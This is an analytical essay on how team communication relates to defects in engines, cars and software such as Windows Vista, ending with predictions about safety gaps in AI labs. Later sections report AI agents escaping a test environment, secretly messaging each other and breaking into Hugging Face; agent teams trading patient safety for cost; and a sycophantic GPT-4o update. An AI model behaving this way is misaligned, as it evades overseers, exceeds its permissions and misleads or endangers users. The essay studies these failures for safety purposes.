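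Subsystems with larger deficits had more warranty repairs. Gokpinar and colleagues found this in 2005 model-year cars and again in 2006 models. The 2006 analysis had 3,159 observations and controlled for earlier warranty incidents, the number of parts and engineers, the share of new parts, and several other factors. The coefficient was 2.44, with a standard error of 0.895, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

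The effect was small, though. An increase of one standard deviation in the deficit (0.068) went with about 0.17 more warranty incidents (2.44 × 0.068), which is less than 4% of the average of 4.54. Given the uncertainty in the coefficient, the increase could be roughly 1% to 6%. By the same calculation, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of change orders that recorded a design error went with about 15% more warranty incidents. This comparison may understate the effect of coordination, because poor communication could cause some of those design errors, and controlling for them would then hide part of that effect.

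Adding the deficit also raised the share of variation the model explained from 64% to 70%. In an ordinary regression, a coefficient this small would add less than half a percentage point. Gokpinar and colleagues used a different kind of model, which may account for the discrepancy, but the six-point rise is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

Reliable Plant quotes Hopp as saying that poor communication accounts for about 20% of design problems. He added that managers in the industry estimate design accounts for about 40% of quality problems. Together, these figures imply that poor communication accounts for about 8% of all quality problems. This is fairly close to the regression result, in which removing the average deficit of 0.115 would reduce warranty incidents by about 6% if the relationship were causal.

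Subsystems with a medium number of connections to the rest of the car had the most warranty repairs. Hopp's explanation is that everyone expects trouble from the most complicated subsystems and pays attention to them, while simple ones need little coordination and the ones in the middle get overlooked. Gokpinar and colleagues add that errors during design kept rising with the number of connections, but so did the resources devoted to fixing them. For the most connected subsystems, these resources were enough to stop the errors from reaching customers.

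Change orders don't depend on anyone's memory, but they omit conversations that nobody recorded, so some of the apparent communication deficits may not be real. The study covers a single car company, and the researchers later described the result as a correlation. A subsystem that managers neglect could easily have both too little communication and too many defects, in which case more meetings alone wouldn't fix it. The company began using an online organization chart to help engineers find the right people to talk to. Hopp hoped to study whether the chart improved the match between the organization and the product. A fall in warranty repairs afterwards would be better evidence than the correlation that poor communication causes defects.

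## Windows Vista, 25 open-source projects and the link to defects

Software leaves better records than engines or cars, because version control systems log every change to a file and who made it. Researchers at Microsoft used such logs to show that code fails more often when people from many parts of the company have edited it. Other researchers have tested congruence directly, with conflicting results. Higher congruence was associated with fewer failures in two commercial projects. At IBM it was sometimes associated with more successful builds and sometimes with fewer, and in 25 open-source projects it had almost no relationship with bugs.

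### Eight measures of who edited the code

Several thousand engineers wrote the more than 50 million lines of code in Windows Vista, which compiled into 3,404 binaries, the program and library files that a computer runs. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili combined the edit log with Microsoft's staff database to find where in the hierarchy each binary's editors worked (*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, 2008). They explain their measures with an invented company of 100 people in three departments, AB (30 people), AC (40) and AD (30).

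Before release, 32 engineers at this company make 250 edits to the code behind a binary called A.dll. People in AB make 200 of the edits, people in AC 40 and people in AD 10. A small group under a manager called ABCA, who is two levels below the head of the department, makes 190 of AB's edits. The owner of a binary is the lowest manager whose engineers make more than 75% of the edits. ABCA's engineers make 76% of all the edits, so ABCA owns A.dll.

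| Measure | A.dll | Expected to go with more failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers who edited it and still work there** | 32 | More |
| **Engineers who edited it and have left** | 0 | More |
| **Edits** | 250 | More |
| **Owner's depth in the hierarchy (department head = 0)** | 2 | Less depth |
| **Owner's group as a share of the department** | 7 of 30 (23%) | Higher |
| **Share of edits from the owner's department** | 200 of 250 (80%) | Lower |
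| **Share of editors who are in the owner's group** | 5 of 32 (16%) | Lower |
| **Departments with more than 10% of the edits** | 2 | More |

Some of these measures can give different results even though they look redundant. One department made 80% of the edits to A.dll, yet only 16% of the people who edited it belonged to the owner's group. Nagappan and colleagues used both figures to account for a few very productive engineers without letting them dominate the result. The 75% threshold, which they took from earlier experience with Windows, can also change who counts as the owner. If engineers in AC had made three of ABCA's 190 edits, ABCA's share would have been 74.8% and the owner would have been someone higher up.

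Thirty-two editors is a realistic number, since Vista binaries that Microsoft carried over from earlier versions of Windows had 31 on average. Only two of those 31 had edited the same binary for Windows Server 2003, the previous release. Thirty-two people form 496 pairs, and most of those people had probably not worked on that code before.

### Predicting which binaries would fail

A binary counted as failure-prone if its failures in the six months after release reached a statistical lower bound calculated from all the binaries. Nagappan and colleagues estimated the probability of this, π, with logistic regression:

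π = *e*ᶻ ÷ (1 + *e*ᶻ), where *z* = *c* + *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + … + *a*₈*X*₈.

Each *X* is one of the eight measures, and each *a* is a weight that the regression fits to the data. The formula keeps π between 0 and 1 for any value of *z*. If π was above 0.5, the model flagged the binary as failure-prone.

The researchers fitted the weights on 2,268 randomly chosen binaries, tested them on the other 1,136, and repeated this with 50 random splits. For comparison, they built five more models from measures that software engineers already used, such as code churn (how much the code had changed) and code coverage (how much of it the tests had run). Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged. The last column is calculated from the other two.

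| Model | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 failure-prone binaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Organizational structure** | 86.2% | 84.0% | 13 |
| **Code churn** | 78.6% | 79.9% | 22 |
| **Code complexity** | 79.3% | 66.0% | 17 |
| **Dependencies** | 74.4% | 69.9% | 24 |
| **Code coverage** | 83.8% | 54.4% | 11 |
| **Bugs found before release** | 73.8% | 62.9% | 22 |

According to O'Reilly's *Organizational Complexity Within Microsoft*, an extract from the book *Making Software*, you could learn more about Vista's bugs from how its developers were organized than from its code. The organizational model had the highest precision and recall. The code coverage model came close on precision but missed almost half of the failure-prone binaries.

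Three of the eight measures (current engineers, departed engineers and edits) barely reflect how the company was organized. The number of edits is also one of the three inputs to the churn model, which did second best overall. Nagappan and colleagues found that all eight measures helped to explain failures, so the five ownership measures probably add something. The paper doesn't report how well those five predict failures on their own.

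The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the binaries used for fitting and testing came from the same release of Windows. Weights fitted to Vista might not work for the next version of Windows, or at another company. Nagappan and colleagues do estimate that a team of 30 engineers with three levels of management is big enough to apply the method.

More importantly for Conway's law, the eight measures of how widely a binary's ownership is spread leave out which binaries depend on each other and who talked to whom. If all 32 editors of A.dll discussed their changes with each other, there would be no mismatch between their communication and their dependencies, however many departments they came from. And one small team's binary could depend on another team's binary without either team knowing. The model would probably rate the first binary as safe, although it has the same kind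 of unmatched interface that damaged the jet engine.

Spread-out ownership probably makes missed conversations more likely, but it could also cause failures in other ways. If nobody clearly owns a binary, for example, nobody may be well placed to decide on a risky bug fix. The causation could also be reversed, since a binary that was already giving trouble may have drawn in engineers from other departments before release.

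### Distance within Microsoft

Vista's developers worked in 59 buildings on 21 campuses in Asia, Europe and North America. Bird and colleagues (2009), in *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, used this spread to test whether physical distance leads to more failures. They assigned each binary to the smallest area whose developers had made at least 75% of its edits. The areas were a building, a group of buildings that share a cafeteria, a campus, a region, a continent and the world. They included the cafeteria group because people meet by chance at lunch. Most binaries came mainly from a single building. Barely 10% were spread more widely than a campus, but that was still more than 380 binaries.

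Binaries spread over more than one region had 9.2% more failures on average than the others. Once the regression included the number of developers, the difference was negligible. Bird and colleagues write that a binary written by 20 developers in Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters, will have about as many defects as one written by 20 developers around the world. When they divided the binaries at each of the other levels and included the number of developers, only the division by continent gave a statistically significant difference, and every estimate was below 9%.

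The number of developers mattered far more than distance. Distance alone explained 2% to 4% of the variation in failures, and adding the number of developers raised this to 33%. The number of engineers is also one of the eight organizational measures, so it may account for a good part of the success of the model built on them.

Bird and colleagues suggest several reasons why distance did so little harm, but they haven't shown that any of them was the cause. All the sites used the same tools and worked to the same release date. Early in the project, experienced staff moved from Redmond to the Indian site in Hyderabad, and most of them were originally from India. Teams held daily calls and took turns working the inconvenient hours. Engineers in different countries often had the same direct manager, so organizational boundaries didn't match geographic ones.

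They conclude that a project would do better with developers spread around the world but close together on the organization chart than with developers in one place but split between departments. This is plausible, but it relies on comparing their results with those of Nagappan and colleagues, and they don't report a model that directly compares the effects of geographic and organizational distance. The weak effect of geographic distance is also a reason for caution about using shared location as a measure of communication. For Vista, that measure would have missed people in different places who were already talking by phone.

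### Congruence and failures in two commercial projects

Cataldo and Herbsleb tested congruence more directly in two projects. One was the data-storage product with 114 developers, and the other was car software that 380 developers wrote in 37 teams at eight sites in Europe and India. They treated two files as dependent if developers had previously changed them together for the same task. The outcome was whether developers had needed to change a file to fix a field defect, which normally means one that appears after release. Field defects were rare in the car project, where they typically lead to a recall, so there the researchers counted defects found during integration and system testing.

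In both projects, files with higher congruence were less likely to have a defect. The table shows how the estimated probability of a defect changed between a measure's lowest and highest observed values, with other factors held at their averages. For comparison, it includes clustering, a purely technical measure that is high if the files a file depends on also depend on each other.

| | Data storage | Cars |
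|---|---|---|
| **Range of congruence (shared team counts as a tie)** | 0.156 to 0.421 | 0.009 to 0.891 |
| **Change in probability of a defect** | −18.6% | −7.6% |
| **Same change for clustering of dependencies** | −71.6% | −90.4% |

These are relative changes, so a reduction of 18.6% would take a probability of 50% down to about 41%. The ranges are very different. Raising congruence by 0.1 was associated with a reduction of roughly 7% in the data-storage project but less than 1% in the car project. Cataldo and Herbsleb think congruence helped more at the data-storage company because its product and processes were less mature. With only two companies, it is hard to separate the effect of maturity from the other differences between them.

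This measure counts a shared team as a tie, so, like the ownership measures for Vista, it gives a good score when one group does all the connected work. The data-storage project provides better evidence because the researchers also had chat logs and comments on change requests. Congruence based on these records, meaning that the people whose work was connected had discussed it, was also associated with fewer defects in the files, even in a model that already included team and location.

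Congruence based on teams fell over time in both projects. In an average month, each engineer's work was connected to that of about 26 other people, and three to five of those connections were new. Some of the new connections were with people in other teams whose work had not been linked to the engineer's for at least three months. In the data-storage project, the 18 developers who made half of the changes became quite good at coordinating through chat and comments, while the rest never did. So even if a team structure fits the product at the start of a project, a small number of busy people may have to repair it constantly.

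### Builds at IBM

Kwan, Schröter and Damian (2011), in *Does Socio-Technical Congruence Have an Effect on Software Build Success?*, expected congruence to help at IBM too. They studied 151 developers at seven sites who were writing Rational Team Concert, a tool for software teams, and measured whether builds succeeded. A build compiles the latest changes into a working program and runs tests on it, so it can fail when two people's changes don't fit together.

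*The Study of Socio-technical Coordination Using A Socio-technical Congruence Model* (Kwan, 2011) explains how the ties were measured. Two developers needed to coordinate if they had both changed the same file for the same build. They counted as having coordinated if both had commented on the same work item, the description of a task, since the previous build. The 191 builds in the sample were 122 continuous builds that developers ran regularly, 55 nightly builds, and 14 integration builds that combined the latest work from every site.

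The results did not fit the hypothesis well. Congruence was related to success only for some types of build, and in some situations higher congruence went with a lower chance of success. Many builds succeeded with a congruence of zero. Kwan and colleagues also found larger coordination gaps in successful builds than in failed ones.

One likely reason is that comments captured only part of the communication. Developers also talked in person, by phone and by instant message, although the team recommended summarizing those discussions in comments. The tool also showed them a feed of their colleagues' changes, so a developer could know about a change without discussing it. *Identifying Coordination Problems in Software Development* (Amrit, van Hillegersberg and Kumar, 2012) summarizes the study and gives a similar explanation, that a distributed team coordinated by means other than direct communication.

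Kwan notes that people in the project communicated when problems arose, so comments can also be a sign of trouble. The builds most at risk of failing may then have had the most discussion, and therefore the highest congruence, which would hide any benefit of talking or even make it look harmful.

### Motifs in 25 open-source projects

The largest test by far is *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, by Mauerer and colleagues. They studied 25 open-source projects, including Hadoop, Spark and Subversion, with between 25 and about 1,350 developers each. They divided each project's history into three-month windows, drew a network of developers and files for each window, and searched it for small patterns called motifs.

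In a square motif, two developers change two files that depend on each other, one file each, and the developers also communicate by email or in comments on an issue. If they don't communicate, the pattern is an anti-motif. A triangle motif has two developers who change the same file and communicate, and it has a matching anti-motif as well. For each file, the researchers counted the motifs (*M*) and anti-motifs (*AM*) that it belonged to, and calculated

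*r* = 2 × (*AM* − *M*) ÷ (*AM* + *M*).

The score, *r*, ranges from −2, when every pair of developers communicated, to 2, when none did. A file with 30 motifs and 10 anti-motifs scores 2 × (10 − 30) ÷ 40 = −1. That file's share of matched pairs is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. In general, *r* = 2 − 4 × (share matched), so *r* is essentially congruence for a single file, on a different scale. A second measure divides *AM* − *M* by the number of lines in the file.

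To check whether the motifs arose by chance, the researchers randomly rewired each network while keeping the number of links that each developer and file had. Motif counts in the real networks were almost always very different from those in the rewired ones, so who communicated about what was not random.

But the pattern was almost unrelated to quality. Mauerer and colleagues used several kinds of regression to relate the scores to bug density (bugs per line of code) and to churn, which they treat as a sign of poor quality if it stays high. File length and the number of developers per file were consistently good predictors. The congruence measure rarely contributed more than 10% of the combined size of the coefficients, and often less than 5%. It seemed to help quality in some periods and harm it in others. Changing the definition of a dependency or comparing congruence with quality in the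 previous or following three months made no real difference.

In the published figures for one project, the database HBase, the median score was 2, the worst possible, and the average was 1.6, which corresponds to a congruence of about 0.1. Developers evidently kept the software working without most of the conversations they should need under the hypothesis. The benefits of matching may also be hard to detect in a project that has so little of it.

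### Why the results differ

Mauerer and colleagues think they disagree with earlier research mainly about interpretation. In Cataldo and colleagues' study of how long tasks took, congruence had a coefficient of −0.05, compared with −0.4 for a task's priority. Mauerer and colleagues argue that congruence is a poor target even if its effect is real, because a manager can easily change a task's priority, while reorganizing people takes a lot of work.

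Cataldo and Herbsleb found that their four kinds of congruence combined were the second most important factor in finishing tasks sooner at the data-storage company. An 18.6% reduction in failures could also be worth some effort, depending on how much damage a failure does.

Another possibility is that congruence matters in firms but not in open-source projects, which were also the main exception to mirroring in the review of 142 studies. The IBM results complicate this explanation because IBM is a firm, but its developers worked unusually openly, with a public issue tracker and a feed of each other's changes. The difference may depend on whether people can see each other's work rather than on who employs them. Mauerer and colleagues consider the distinction between firms and open-source projects minor, since companies have adopted many of the same tools and methods.

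They also suggest that if congruence affects quality, the effect must appear at a higher level than pairs of files. The studies of the jet engine and of warranty repairs, which did find a link with product problems, looked at whole components or subsystems. But Cataldo and Herbsleb found an effect on individual files, so the level of analysis can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of outcome may matter more. A failed build shows up quickly, and someone fixes it. Bug density gives equal weight to trivial and serious bugs. The field defects at the data-storage company had passed all of its tests, and conversation between teams is most valuable for such faults because nothing else will catch them. This is a guess, since no study has tested it by comparing the outcomes within one project.

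All 25 open-source projects had average coupling, meaning that changes in one part moderately affected other parts. Mauerer and colleagues expect that communication might matter more in very tightly coupled systems. A large AI model could be such a system.

### Which claims hold up

*Conway's Law Revisited* concludes that the benefits of matching teams to the product are less clear for software than for physical products, and the evidence here supports that. The most consistent finding, which is much simpler than Conway's law, is that code has more defects when more people have worked on it. This holds in both analyses of Vista and in the open-source projects. Spread-out ownership is a well-supported predictor of failures in one very large product. The link between congruence and fewer defects is modest in two commercial projects, unreliable at IBM and practically absent in open source.

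None of these researchers changed how anyone was organized, so they can't say whether doing so would have prevented defects. But a company can still use their findings to decide where to look for defects. It can see from its own records which components many departments have edited and test those harder, without knowing why they fail more often. It can't find unmatched interfaces this way.

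## Where these findings predict safety gaps in an AI lab

The research on engines, cars and software suggests five predictions about where an AI lab's safety system is most likely to fail. They are only predictions, since none of those studies examined a lab that trains large models. A small invented lab helps show how the gaps arise.

### A lab with five teams

Suppose a lab has five teams, each responsible for one part of its safety system. The preference team turns users' ratings into rewards, and the safety training team teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The evaluation team tests the finished model, the prompt team writes the system prompt, and the monitoring team watches the model in use. Five of the ten possible pairs of teams have parts that depend on each other, but the teams talk to each other in only two of those five pairs.

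| Parts that depend on each other | Why | Do the teams talk? |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference rewards and safety training** | Both change the same model | Yes |
| **Safety training and evaluation** | Tests should cover what the training aims to teach | Yes |
| **Preference rewards and evaluation** | A new reward can cause a fault that has no test | No |
| **Evaluation and system prompt** | Test results may not hold after an edit to the prompt | No |
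| **Safety training and monitoring** | Trainers need to know which attacks work on the released model | No |

Congruence is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. If the prompt team starts telling the evaluation team about its edits, congruence rises to 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. A tie between the preference and evaluation teams would raise it by the same amount but probably help less, because the safety training team already talks to both and can pass news between them, while the prompt team has no contact with anyone. Once the prompt team has that contact, the worst remaining gap is around the monitoring team, which still talks to nobody, so the lab could train its next model without learning how users broke the last one.

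Extra ties between teams can also do harm. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who work on or close to red teaming. One of them said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the bugs they expect from that training, and become less creative. This is one person's view, but it is a reason not to simply put testers and developers in the same team.

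### Why training is different from code

Dividing work into modules protects teams from each other's changes less in model training than in ordinary software, because every team's data alters the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

Suppose each team has a loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at that team's task. The gradient of the loss, *g*, is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, so training moves the weights a small step the other way. If the lab trains on team 1's data with a step size of η, team 2's loss also changes:

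change in team 2's loss ≈ −η (*g*₁ · *g*₂).

The dot product *g*₁ · *g*₂ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Team 1's training helps team 2 if the dot product is positive and undoes some of team 2's work if it is negative. For a model with only two weights and gradients of (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), the dot product is −0.5, so a step of 0.1 by team 1 raises team 2's loss by about 0.05. This dependency changes during training because the gradients do.

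OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a likely example. In July 2026, AI agents (models that can operate a computer by themselves) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on separate tasks and had no permission to communicate, but they left each other messages and shared what they found. OpenAI believes this behaviour began in training that taught agents to work together, then spread to tasks where nobody had allowed it. OpenAI doesn't say whether one team or several built that training.

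A lab therefore can't rely on pairs of teams to warn each other about trained behaviour. The owners of 50 training environments would form 1,225 pairs, and most pairs wouldn't know what to warn each other about, so the lab also has to test the model trained on all the environments together. The predictions should be easier to check for filters, system prompts and monitors, because engineers can inspect those directly.

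### Prediction 1: Faults gather at joins between teams

An AI lab should have more faults per dependency between teams than within them. This prediction comes from the jet engine project, where teams in different groups left 52% of their interfaces undiscussed, compared with 19% for teams in the same group. If every undiscussed interface were equally dangerous, an interface between groups would be about 2.7 times as likely to cause trouble as one within a group.

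About 59% of the engine's interfaces were between groups, so most faults would have occurred there even if discussion made no difference. Finding most faults there therefore doesn't show that a lack of discussion caused them. If only undiscussed interfaces caused faults, the share between groups would have been 80%. Reliably telling 59% from 80% would take about 30 independent incidents, so a few well-documented cases aren't enough.

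### Prediction 2: People miss weak or indirect dependencies

The engine teams discussed strong interfaces more often than weak ones. People at an AI lab are probably more likely to forget to mention a small change to a reward weight or one new line in a system prompt than a whole new model. They will probably also miss indirect effects. For example, a reward might make answers longer, and the longer answers might get past a filter tested only on short ones. The people responsible for the reward and the filter may never have had a reason to meet.

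Sosa and colleagues found no clear difference of this kind for interfaces between groups, where engineers had mistaken many strong interfaces for weak ones. The prediction is therefore about which dependencies people believed were weak. People can easily say after an incident that a dependency had looked unimportant, so good evidence would have to date from before the incident, such as a release note that called the change minor.

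### Prediction 3: Properties that no team owns fail more often

Honesty and the willingness to stop when a task turns out to be impossible are properties of the whole model. Many teams affect such properties, and it is easy for none of them to be responsible. The results for Windows Vista, where spread-out ownership went with more failures, offer some support for this. Experiments on teams of AI agents provide more direct evidence.

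In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same Claude model. In the basic team, a manager divided the job among eight coders, who couldn't message each other. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500.

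Those goals conflict. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. That costs an average of $1,445 per patient even if it treats nobody unnecessarily. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs, and teams usually gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

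Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Single agents' average advantage over teams fell from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program. When they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

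More communication didn't reliably help. A group chat partly closed the gap for two models. Peer review didn't close it, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety didn't close it either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the finished program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code.

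This suggests that ownership has an effect that ties alone don't. A lab could have a congruence of 1 and still have nobody who feels responsible for the result. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dividing responsibility can support effective checks when everyone's role and power to intervene are clear.

Human employees may behave differently from AI agents, and all of these agents came from one company. In a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the recorded behaviours explained much less of the gap. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another.

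### Prediction 4: Researchers' knowledge does not reach the people who decide on launch

In her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure can keep safety information from those who need it, without anyone hiding it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI labs. One of its examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had got used to dealing with small anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them, so what they knew didn't reach people who could have acted on it.

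Barkett and colleagues argue that safety teams, product teams and leaders at AI labs also have different information and incentives. Their evidence about labs is mostly public statements by researchers who resigned. They admit that this evidence is consistent with their theory but doesn't prove it.

According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, in late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and getting online without permission. On July 5, OpenAI began responding to a security incident that the agents had caused, but the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The tests restarted on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days. Although the decision was about restarting a test rather than launching a product, it shows the gap that this prediction describes.

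According to OpenAI's technical report, however, responders had traced suspicious activity to the evaluation by June 27 and found that agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. So at least some of the people with a say over the run had the information and misjudged it. A better channel to the leaders might have helped, but only if the people using it had recognized that the activity warranted a warning.

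People also have to feel able to use the channels they have. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes safety culture as what allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety demands it, and warns against treating culture as a component an organization can install. For example, a lab might add researchers to its launch meeting, but they might still not feel able to object.

### Prediction 5: New kinds of systems create dependencies that old teams do not reflect

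In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) tried to explain why established companies sometimes fail at products built from technology they already understand. They distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components work together. An architectural innovation keeps the main components but links them in a new way. For example, a company that makes large ceiling fans knows about motors and blades, but these parts affect each other differently in a small portable fan.

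Over time, a company builds its knowledge of these links into its routines. The motor and blade designers meet every week because their parts used to affect each other in important ways. Engineers learn which information they can ignore, and first try whatever solved similar problems before. When the architecture changes, the same people keep meeting but may discuss the wrong things. A congruence score based on the old list of dependencies could therefore stay high while the match between communication and the actual dependencies gets worse.

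Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They gathered data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four architectural changes, and a new company took the lead each time. Canon's share of sales fell from 67% in one generation of machines to 21% in the next. Perkin-Elmer's fell from 78% to 10%, and GCA's from 55% to 12%.

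In 1973, the company Kasper had about half the market for contact aligners, which hold the patterned mask against the wafer. Newer machines held the mask slightly above the wafer, so the mechanism that set the gap became critical, and its accuracy depended on how it fitted with the other parts. Kasper only slightly modified its old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, it mostly blamed wafer-processing errors, which had been the main problem with its earlier machines. A team at Kasper then examined Canon's better machine and called it "merely a copy" of their own.

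GCA had a similar problem with a later generation. It had divided its engineers by component, and few of them were responsible for the interactions between components that made Nikon's machine better. Henderson and Clark acknowledge that other things contributed to these failures, including several changes of top management at Kasper. They chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect, and they studied lost sales, which are very different from safety failures.

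Still, the mechanism could easily apply to an AI lab that moves from chatbots to agents. When a lab evaluates a chatbot, the worst result is usually some bad text that a researcher reads. An agent under evaluation can attack other computers, so the people who run evaluations start to depend on the people who do monitoring and security. In the five-team example, this would add a sixth dependency, between evaluation and monitoring, and congruence would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 even if the teams communicated as much as before. Models that write out their reasoning create another dependency, between the people who reward the model and the people who monitor its chain of thought.

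OpenAI was already monitoring models' reasoning in many of its large training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident. This gap fits the prediction, but OpenAI doesn't say that old team boundaries caused it, so that explanation is an inference.

### What would count against the predictions

A fault counts against the first prediction if one team caused it and could have caught it with its own tests, such as by checking a grader on a few known answers. If most faults were like this, labs would gain more from careful work within teams than from better contact between them.

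Sometimes a lab releases a model even though everyone responsible for the decision knows about a fault. Barkett and colleagues cite a congressional investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, which found that managers at the US aviation regulator had overruled their own engineers' concerns about the certification process. The decision to let OpenAI's evaluation continue on June 27 partly fits this pattern, although the staff may not have understood how serious the activity was.

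Other faults are beyond current science, so no conversation would have revealed them. OpenAI had tested the environment its agents escaped from, but the agents got out through flaws that were unknown at the time. However, the company concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This suggests the escape was hard to foresee but possible to detect. The monitor is a newer version, though, and an older one might have done worse.

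### Haste, incentives and technical difficulty

Even a fault at a join between two teams may have another cause. The table shows what evidence would favour each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|
| **Missing contact between teams** | Someone had information that another team needed and never received |
| **Haste** | Faults increase when schedules get shorter, within teams as well as between them |
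| **Incentives** | Decision-makers knew of the fault, and fixing it would have cost money, users or time |
| **Technical difficulty** | Labs with different team structures have the same fault at about the same time |

Ren and colleagues' interviews give some support to the idea that haste and incentives cause safety gaps. Eleven participants said that red teaming started only after the software had been built, and four described it starting just before release, when fixing a serious problem is expensive. One tester recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. An engineer at another company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would go after the least compliant. The sample is small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red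 teaming, so the interviews can't show how common such pressure is.

Barkett and colleagues describe a slower process, the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a risky practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. Under commercial pressure, those who want to delay a launch end up having to prove that it is dangerous. To distinguish this drift from honest learning, the researchers suggest checking whether labs revise their safety policies in response to new safety findings or to competitors' moves.

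These explanations overlap with missing contact between teams. A lab in a hurry may cancel meetings between teams first, and managers may keep a safety team at a distance because its findings delay launches. The teams then do lack contact, but this is a symptom of time pressure, so a new weekly meeting probably won't last.

### The bias in published incidents

Outsiders see only the incidents that become public. Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta made similar admissions afterwards, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Without an outside victim, the public might have heard about these cases much later or not at all.

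Labs also choose how to explain an incident, and admitting poor communication is probably less embarrassing than admitting a decision to release a model with a known fault. Suppose a lab has 20 serious faults, ten from missed communication and ten that managers knew about. If it publishes explanations for eight of the communication faults and two of the known ones, communication will account for 80% of the published explanations but only half of the faults. The bias could also go the other way if a lab describes a failure between two teams as purely technical.

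The record also leaves out successes and gaps between teams that never cause a major setback, like most of those in the jet engine project. In a large AI lab, somebody has probably worried about almost everything, so it isn't surprising when an investigation finds an early warning. To judge whether the lab should have acted on it, you'd need to know how many similar warnings came to nothing. A fair test of the predictions would use a lab's internal list of faults, including those that staff caught in time.

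## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI published a detailed explanation on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The two accounts mostly agree, but they differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers had identified the fault before launch. This difference affects whether a lack of communication or a bad decision better explains the failure.

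### From rollout to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This worried OpenAI because such behavior can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

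By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours.

### How the training went wrong

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones involving user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

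Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the primary reward scores a frank answer 3 points higher than a flattering one. The thumbs reward and another change to the training each favour the flattering answer by 2 points. Engineers who tested each change separately would see nothing wrong, because the frank answer would still score 1 point higher. With both changes, it scores 1 point lower, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

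But OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and the combination may have mattered less than that explanation suggests. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy, so a change could look beneficial on its own and still make the model more sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that later examined the update's components blamed one that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

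Part of the problem predated the April update. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI restored. The company didn't want to go back further because doing so would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but hundreds of millions of people kept using a model that still had some of it.

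### What each layer of review covered

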